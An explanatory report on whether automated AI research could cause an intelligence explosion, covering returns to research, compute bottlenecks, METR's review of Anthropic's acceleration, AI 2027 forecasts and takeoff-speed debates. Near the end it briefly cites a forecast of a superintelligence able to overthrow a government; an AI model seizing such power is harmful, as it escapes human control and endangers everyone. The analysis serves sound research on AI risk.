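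Davidson's later work with Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), adds links between different kinds of research. Better software can help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips make software research faster. Research also raises economic output, which pays for more research. With these links, progress can accelerate even if it would not do so in any single field by itself.

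Faster AI research may still not transform the economy. In a review of the economic literature, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up that change but might not cause it on its own.

### The time each round takes

When r is above 1, the equation predicts infinite efficiency at a definite date. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, examined this prediction in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* in August 2026. He thinks the equation leaves out an important factor, the time each round of improvement takes.

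The equation treats improvement as continuous, so every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a developer designs a model, trains it and only then uses it to work on its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Growth can only become infinite by a definite date if infinitely many cycles finish before then. If the generation time can never fall below, say, a month, only twelve cycles fit into a year. Each may add an enormous amount, but their total is still finite.

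The length of each round must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total time finite. Halving it each round, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 speed explosion, is fast enough. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and the curve never goes vertical. Once the rounds shrink fast enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, and adding the same small amount every time is enough to make the curve go vertical.

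Ord thinks there is very likely a floor on the generation time. Designing a successor to today's best chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes the model good at research, so he expects the gains from this to run out soon. Eth and Davidson likewise didn't assume that training runs could keep getting shorter indefinitely.

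Growth can still get faster for a long time under these conditions. Ord finds it plausible that progress will start at a steady rate set by human researchers, speed up as AI shortens each round, and then settle at a much higher steady rate before levelling off. He warns that this could be dangerous even without an explosion, because a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, he said recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

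This counts against the versions of the old argument that predict the fastest growth, such as Bostrom's model, which has no delay between rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could avoid the delay by first improving its own code, but that does little for a system whose abilities come mostly from training.

Ord also shows that short-term measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at levels of ability not yet reached.

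### Measuring the loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at measurement. The nine economists asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Their answer depends on three links.

They estimate the return to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort also tripled each year. This gives an r of 1.

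To estimate how much algorithmic improvements add to a model's ability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

The last link is how much one more ECI point adds to research productivity. They had almost no data on this, so they worked out how large the effect would have to be to sustain the loop. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes its developer's research 15% more productive. With a return of 1, the algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient, which is worth about one more ECI point. The next model can then repeat the process without extra people or chips. The loop speeds up if the productivity gain per point is more than 15%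 and slows down if it is less.

Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic's models for comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. If research effort had also risen fourfold, each ECI point would have added about 9%. Reaching 15% a point would have required about a ninefold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and faster engineers do not speed up all of research in proportion. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out reaching the 15% threshold soon.

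The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates differ widely. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, and covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. For the whole development process, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated in 2025 that progress was 3.5-fold a year, and Ho estimated in early 2026 that it was tenfold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found slower progress in pretraining, especially for small models. The last two columns below show the results of the same formula for each estimate, with research effort still tripling each year.

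| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| Ho, 2026 | 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, though, so this does not show that the loop is sustaining itself. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on an estimate that could be wrong by enough to reverse it.

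Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published in September 2026. He calculated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the gap between 9% and 15% is less than twofold. He too asks for better data, and he acknowledges that he may be underestimating AI progress, as many forecasters have.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published another sceptical analysis in autumn 2026. By Smith's account on Noahpinion, they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from an economic model of the loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

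The rising cost is good evidence that better AI requires spending, but it does not determine r. Moore's law also needed ever more research, yet r for chips was still far above 1. The result also depends on the unit of progress. If every 2.7-fold increase in compute adds the same 6.5 ECI points, each point takes more compute than the one before, even if algorithms never get harder to improve. The analysis does show that progress so far has relied on growing spending, which a software-only explosion would have to do without. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, sceptics of METR's findings on Anthropic similarly argued that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' abilities.

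Even a gain above 15% might not last because, as Thorstad warned, the parts of the process that AI cannot improve would eventually hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth in spurts, because AI is likely to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, than with new model designs. For the same reason, they think AI could improve rapidly in programming and mathematics but much more slowly elsewhere.

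### When researchers queue for chips

The discussion so far has treated research effort as a single quantity, but AI systems that do research need compute to test their ideas as well as to run. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute for the final training of the models it released, and that most of the rest went to experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that the supply of compute for experiments, rather than of researchers, holds AI companies back. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the work would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute.

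A laboratory might have 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a week. If every idea needs its own experiment before anyone can build on it, adding 900 researchers lengthens the queue for chips without speeding up progress. In that case, researchers and chips are complements. If researchers can replace some experiments with analysis, or learn as much from experiments that use fewer chips, then researchers and chips are substitutes, and a larger staff makes faster progress on the same chips.

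Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for perfect complements and rises as one input becomes better able to replace the other. In a standard formula, with L for researchers and E for experimental compute, research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If L and E both start at 1 and only the number of researchers grows, effort rises as follows.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
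|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1 and experimental compute is fixed, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit. At σ = 0.5, an AI company could at most double its research effort, however many AI researchers it ran. That would leave almost no growth in research effort to sustain the loop.

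In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies from how they divided their spending as the price of compute changed relative to researchers' pay. A company that shifts strongly towards the cheaper input is treating the two as substitutes. In their baseline model, researchers and compute were strong substitutes, so a software-only explosion could happen.

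They then accounted for the growing size of experiments near the scale of the best current models. A company with ten times as many chips as before may still be unable to run more of these experiments. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to about 0, which would stop the loop unless the supply of compute also grew.

Both estimates use the same limited data, with especially poor measures of research compute and wages, so the choice between them depends on a judgment about how AI research works. If ideas that succeed in small models usually succeed in large ones, the baseline is closer to the truth. Otherwise, researchers need large tests, and the other estimate is closer. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's team, which called the findings inconclusive in its paper and suggested an experiment that would randomly vary how many people and how much compute research teams receive.

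Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, thinks the emphasis on intelligence is a mistake. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Besiroglu expects very rapid economic growth from AI, but he thinks it will need many complementary changes that a single system improving in isolation cannot make.

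Davidson's models contain a partial reply. In them, AI labour is compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a fixed stock of chips can do more work as the software improves. The same reasoning extends to many experiments. When efficiency doubles, a test that needed 1,000 chips needs 500, and the laboratory can run twice as many. The capacity for experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, so the queue need not get longer. This works for tests that compare models of a given ability, but not for a test that must use as much compute as the company's largest training run, because that test takes up the same share of the chips however good the software is.

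### Gains that appear only at large scale

The reply also assumes that better algorithms help equally on any amount of compute, but Gundlach and colleagues found that two advances in particular saved far more compute in large models than in small ones. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models now use. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Developers who kept scaling up improved their efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands, while those who stayed small gained little more from algorithms than from better hardware.

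Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what this could mean, in which a model's ability equals its training compute T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because T is now the limit. If the company then doubles T to 20, ability rises to 400. In such a world, automated researchers could keep finding better algorithms and still have to wait for more chips before their models improved.

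Not all the evidence supports this. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models tested for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale and found a negligible effect. Cunningham and colleagues regard Gundlach's evidence of such an advantage as conclusive, but they mention another possible reason for the pattern. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had a strong incentive to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find improvements that suit the chips they have. Nobody has tested this, because compute grew throughout the period the data cover.

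These results are worse than those on r for the old picture of a small project that improves its software in secret. A group with modest hardware would gain less from known algorithms and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, would also have more trouble discovering new ones. It could do better only if the whole industry has overlooked large gains at small scale. Large companies are less constrained, since they already have the computers needed to benefit from the known methods.

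Davidson and his co-authors also argue that AI can ease the shortage of compute by earning the money to buy more. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, higher output finances further research, so the supply of compute need not stay fixed. A company's revenue can also pay for more compute long before world output grows noticeably faster. This strengthens the loop but also slows it, because somebody has to sell the products, make the chips and build the data centres before the next round can begin.

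## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Economists modeled self-improving AI with very little data on how much AI helps its developers. METR provided more in late 2026, when it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and concluded that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. The implications for an intelligence explosion depend on what doubled and why.

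### What counts as a speed-up

AI-attributable acceleration is how many times faster AI progress is because AI helps with the research. At a value of 1.7, a company makes as much progress in one year as the same staff with the same chips would make in 1.7 years without AI. The figure excludes any speed-up from hiring more people or buying more computers.

AI can speed up coding much more than it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half deciding what to try and waiting for results. An AI that makes the coding twelve times faster makes the researcher only about 1.8 times as productive. An AI company may gain even less, because its researchers share a limited supply of chips.

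Part of a company's progress also comes from using more compute for training, and AI assistants don't add compute. If better software and more compute each contribute half of the progress, and AI speeds up only the software, then software research has to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, likewise says in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a 1.7-fold acceleration of progress is a much bigger deal than employees being 1.7 times as productive.

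A constant speed-up, even a large one, does not produce an explosion. A company that always works at twice the old rate makes six years of progress every three years. If the multiplier doubles every year, from 2 to 4 to 8, the first three years bring fourteen years of progress, and the fourth year alone brings sixteen. For an explosion, improvements in the models must keep raising the multiplier. Whether they do depends, as the research equation showed, on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much the work needs more chips.

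### Two measures of progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used, has no natural unit. The method has to estimate both how hard each test is and how able each model is, so a claim that scores now rise twice as fast depends partly on how the index spaces easy and hard tasks. Chalmers raised the same problem about measures of intelligence in 2010, and it matters a good deal for METR's result.

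METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to understand: how long a task takes people. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps, which take a software developer a few seconds, to research problems, which might take an expert eight hours. METR timed people on each task and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

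By this measure, progress has been very fast. The 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, which cuts the doubling time from about seven and a half months to a little over three and a half. The post also predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

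A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable on shorter tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's upper limit for the 50% horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data. The benchmark also favours tasks that a computer can grade, and real research includes a lot of work with no clear right answer.

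### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their list of what Anthropic gave them. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about fifteen interviews and often met two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the speed-up. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

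The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made as much progress on these benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to the passage quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

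Much of the new evidence comes from unreleased models. METR included three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October, The Indian Express reported. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had given in its Haiku 5.5 documentation because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz accepts that one could argue from the released models alone for a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change in the rate. The unreleased models make that explanation less plausible because scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

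The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR also varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR thought most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be almost no acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone cannot establish a doubling.

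METR's overall judgment draws on other evidence, much of it confidential. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though some disagreed. METR "would not be surprised" by a real figure nearer to 1.3 or to 3, but it attaches no probability to these numbers and does not treat them as limits. Infobae, however, wrote that the true figure could lie between 1.3 and 3, and Mowshowitz called this range a confidence interval.

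The estimate may be too high, because AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. If its earlier rate was a fifth below normal, for example, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. But METR also says the estimate may be too low, because some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and gains in AECI have sometimes understated the models' growing effect in the real world.

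METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, chips for experiments or new algorithmic ideas, and saw no evidence of a significant one. This is only limited evidence about whether researchers will have to queue for chips, which is disputed. METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its current view.

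### What the public cannot check

Under the agreement, METR could publish its main conclusions, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers can see that METR relied on more than the benchmark scores, but they usually can't see what else it relied on. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret much of this evidence, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

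Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with much of what METR had found. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is making the company's research faster, though it is "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

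METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models and credits to use them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's interests are less clear. It had a reason to appear to be making fast progress because it was about to sell shares to the public, but its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down, which gave it a reason to look worried.

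Anthropic described the speed-up more cautiously in public than in private in at least one respect. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

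In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic could have sped up without AI, by hiring better researchers or fixing old mistakes. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It thought that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

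If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, the figure attributable to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues draw the same figure from METR's report. Other values that METR would not find surprising give very different results.

| Overall acceleration | AI's share of the extra: 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
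| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

The table's estimates range from AI adding a couple of months' progress each year (top left) to AI tripling the pace (bottom right). The central figure is a reasonable best guess, but it is the product of an uncertain measurement and a subjective estimate.

Garicano and Imas, whose economic analysis suggested that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find, attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. Naam points out in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists' analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. He adds that part of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with other companies' best models, which is usually easier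 than extending the lead.

Anthropic is also only one company, and OpenAI found a much smaller effect, so a twofold speed-up may not be typical even among the leading developers.

### What staff report and what experiments find

Anthropic's employees describe much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji reactions, they reported in October that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, about double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the result as very weak evidence, and as a measure of employees' productivity rather than of AI progress, since people can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate.

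The interviews are more useful because they show how AI helps. One researcher explained that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now test far more ideas. That is a real gain, but each additional experiment also needs chips, and some of the skipped ideas were presumably less promising.

METR has tested this kind of self-report in experiments with open-source software developers. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. In a later round, reported in February 2026, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less. The confidence intervals for both later estimates include no effect and a slowdown.

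The later results probably understate the benefit, because the developers and tasks that would have gained most from AI were often missing from the experiment. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up the developers it studied by late 2025, but couldn't say by how much. It also warned that developers' own estimates of their speed-up could be quite unreliable, so the missing cases don't show that the very high self-reports were right.

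Another problem with surveys is that people can save time without producing much more of value. If AI lets an engineer write ten reports that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, the engineer is faster at writing reports but may not be ten times as useful. For this reason, METR asked about speed and value separately in its May 2026 survey of AI use, but it still found that people struggled to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. That month, METR also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

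Records of work don't depend on people's memories, but they are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and concise as it was before 2025, which is a large assumption if AI writes longer programs than people do. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

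Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research AI carries out. It runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work involved AI at least as a collaborator, and no area had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform.

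The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is large, but it doesn't by itself show how much faster the work is going. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up also depends on how much AI helps with the other 74%, and on whether the tasks that AI leads were holding up other work. The ratings are also less reliable because Anthropic used AI to help judge work that AI had done.

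All this evidence fits METR's description of AI that mainly assists human researchers. In its history of the process, Anthropic says that agents now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It places "closing the loop", where agents build and train the next models themselves, at an unspecified future date. METR's interviewees saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important.

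### AI 2027 as a dated test

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all of a company's programming in early 2027 and research by AI produces superintelligence by the end of that year. *AI 2027* includes many predictions with numbers and dates, so it is easier to check against events than most of the older writing on takeoff.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the scenario's first year of predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They scored each one by pace, where 100% means reality moved as fast as the scenario. The quantitative measures came out at about 65% overall, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July, with more data, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

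The results varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. Progress on time horizons was slightly faster than the scenario's underlying model had implied, but only two-thirds as fast as the published curve, which didn't match the model because it was drawn incorrectly.

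A slower pace delays the scenario but doesn't rule it out. At 65% of the predicted speed, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same calculation gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be somewhat later than the 65% range, because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

The speed-up from AI itself was one of the measures that lagged. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so by the end of that year it had only reached the level they originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

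Their own forecasting model had rated this unlikely. In August 2026, even the version using Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive, put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

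When a measurement gives a result that was very unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR's evidence is ten times as likely if the speed-up is 1.7 or more as it is if the speed-up is smaller. Someone who gave a speed-up that large a 4% chance should then raise their estimate to only about 29%. Someone who never trusted the model much should move further, and the forecasters evidently thought the model was mostly at fault. But they looked for the reason and could not reach a strong conclusion.

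The forecasters now expect what they call a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, which was the earliest forecast in the group. The forecasters' individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

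They reached this date by several methods, most of which extend a recent trend.

| What the method extends or assumes | Predicted date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Progress in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| The growing research speed-up from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
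| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of them rely on Anthropic's figures about itself and the earliest date comes from the small fraction of model runs that match METR's estimate of the speed-up. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, more than 96% of runs did not reach that speed-up, so the runs that did have unusual assumptions. When the forecasters also required the speed-up in May 2026 to be only 1.2, the predicted date moved later, because runs that met both conditions tended to show slower growth.

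The multiplier's assumed rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November matters more for an explosion than the level it reached. But nobody has measured the multiplier twice by the same method, and the May figure is an estimate made with hindsight. METR's staff thought the lack of visible bottlenecks created a significant risk of further acceleration, which is a weaker claim than saying that it has begun.

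### Tasks inside AI companies

Ramez Naam disputes that benchmark results carry over to real research. In September 2026, OpenAI published AI's monthly success rates on its employees' real tasks from January to July, grouped by task length. Google released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its series in November. Naam calculates from these figures that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

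Benchmarks suggest much longer horizons. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional ECI points. Extending that relationship to current models gives horizons 33 times as long as the one Naam finds at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario overshoots by more than a hundredfold. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in the scenario or under METR's trend, so the gap is widening.

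His number for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that the AI used, so he has not chosen the figures to make AI look bad. Part of the gap also comes from how METR times tasks. It measures how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the field may need only a tenth as long. That could account for a factor of ten, leaving a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google.

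The remaining gap may reflect how employees use AI as well as how good it is. If they respond to a better model by giving it harder and vaguer tasks, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat while the model becomes more useful. An 80% success rate is also a demanding standard for an assistant. When an attempt takes little effort and a failure is easy to spot, a researcher can save time with a model that succeeds half the time.

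For these reasons, Naam's figures do not refute METR's. A company whose researchers give AI hundreds of 15-minute tasks a day could plausibly double its pace even if AI could never finish a week's work alone. His figures are stronger evidence against the forecast that AI will be able to replace human researchers in 2027. That would require AI to handle long, messy projects reliably, and the data from inside the two companies show it improving at this more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

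Naam relies mainly on OpenAI's and Google's data because Anthropic has not published comparable detail, and he calls the redactions in METR's report irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. But all the figures in this dispute come from AI companies, which decide what to record and release. Outsiders have run the benchmark tests on public models and the experiments with open-source developers, but neither measures how fast research moves inside a company.

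Forecasts for the next few years still differ widely. In a debate with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, who co-founded the automation company with Besiroglu, put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both estimates are high for an unprecedented event, and the two men disagree less than Hanson and Yudkowsky did in 2008.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual progress, put the chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow a government would exist within a year at about one in three. His estimate was one of the most alarming. If no such system exists by November 2027, that will count against his estimate only slightly, because he gave that outcome about a two in three chance.

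## Sudden jumps or steady progress

If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate, a year at the new pace puts the company one year ahead of its old trend, which is a small jump despite the large speed-up. Fast progress alone is not evidence for the more abrupt change that Yudkowsky's arguments also predict, a system that can do things nobody would have expected of AI for many more years.

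### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what an observer would have expected from the earlier trend. It measures a discontinuity's size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the best machine scored 600 units five years ago, progress had been two units a year, and a new machine scores 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large.

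Growth can be steep without any jumps, but it can look like a jump to someone who extends the wrong kind of curve. If a quantity grows tenfold every year, someone who sees the values 1 and 10 and draws a straight line through them will expect 19 next. When the value turns out to be 100, they will record ten years of progress in one.

Measuring in years also makes jumps look small in a field that already moves fast. Before 2024, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven and a half months. If a model went overnight from half-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year, that would be about twelve doublings, or seven and a half years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts would not count this as even a moderate discontinuity, because it is less than ten years of progress, but it is the sort of leap Yudkowsky has in mind. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore only weak reassurance.

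### Why ability might jump

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the gap between chimpanzees and people. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first produced a somewhat cleverer animal, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Perhaps most increases in an AI model's size will also bring modest improvements, and one will bring a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

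Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding in forests, not for doing science, so simple changes that would have made them much better at technology could go unused for a very long time. He argues that AI companies want useful products, so they will adopt such changes as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales leap when it opens one, but only because it had made an oversight that few real companies would make.

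In an online debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select people for nuclear engineering either. It shaped their brains for chipping flint and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also build a reactor. He infers that a small change in design can bring many abilities at once.

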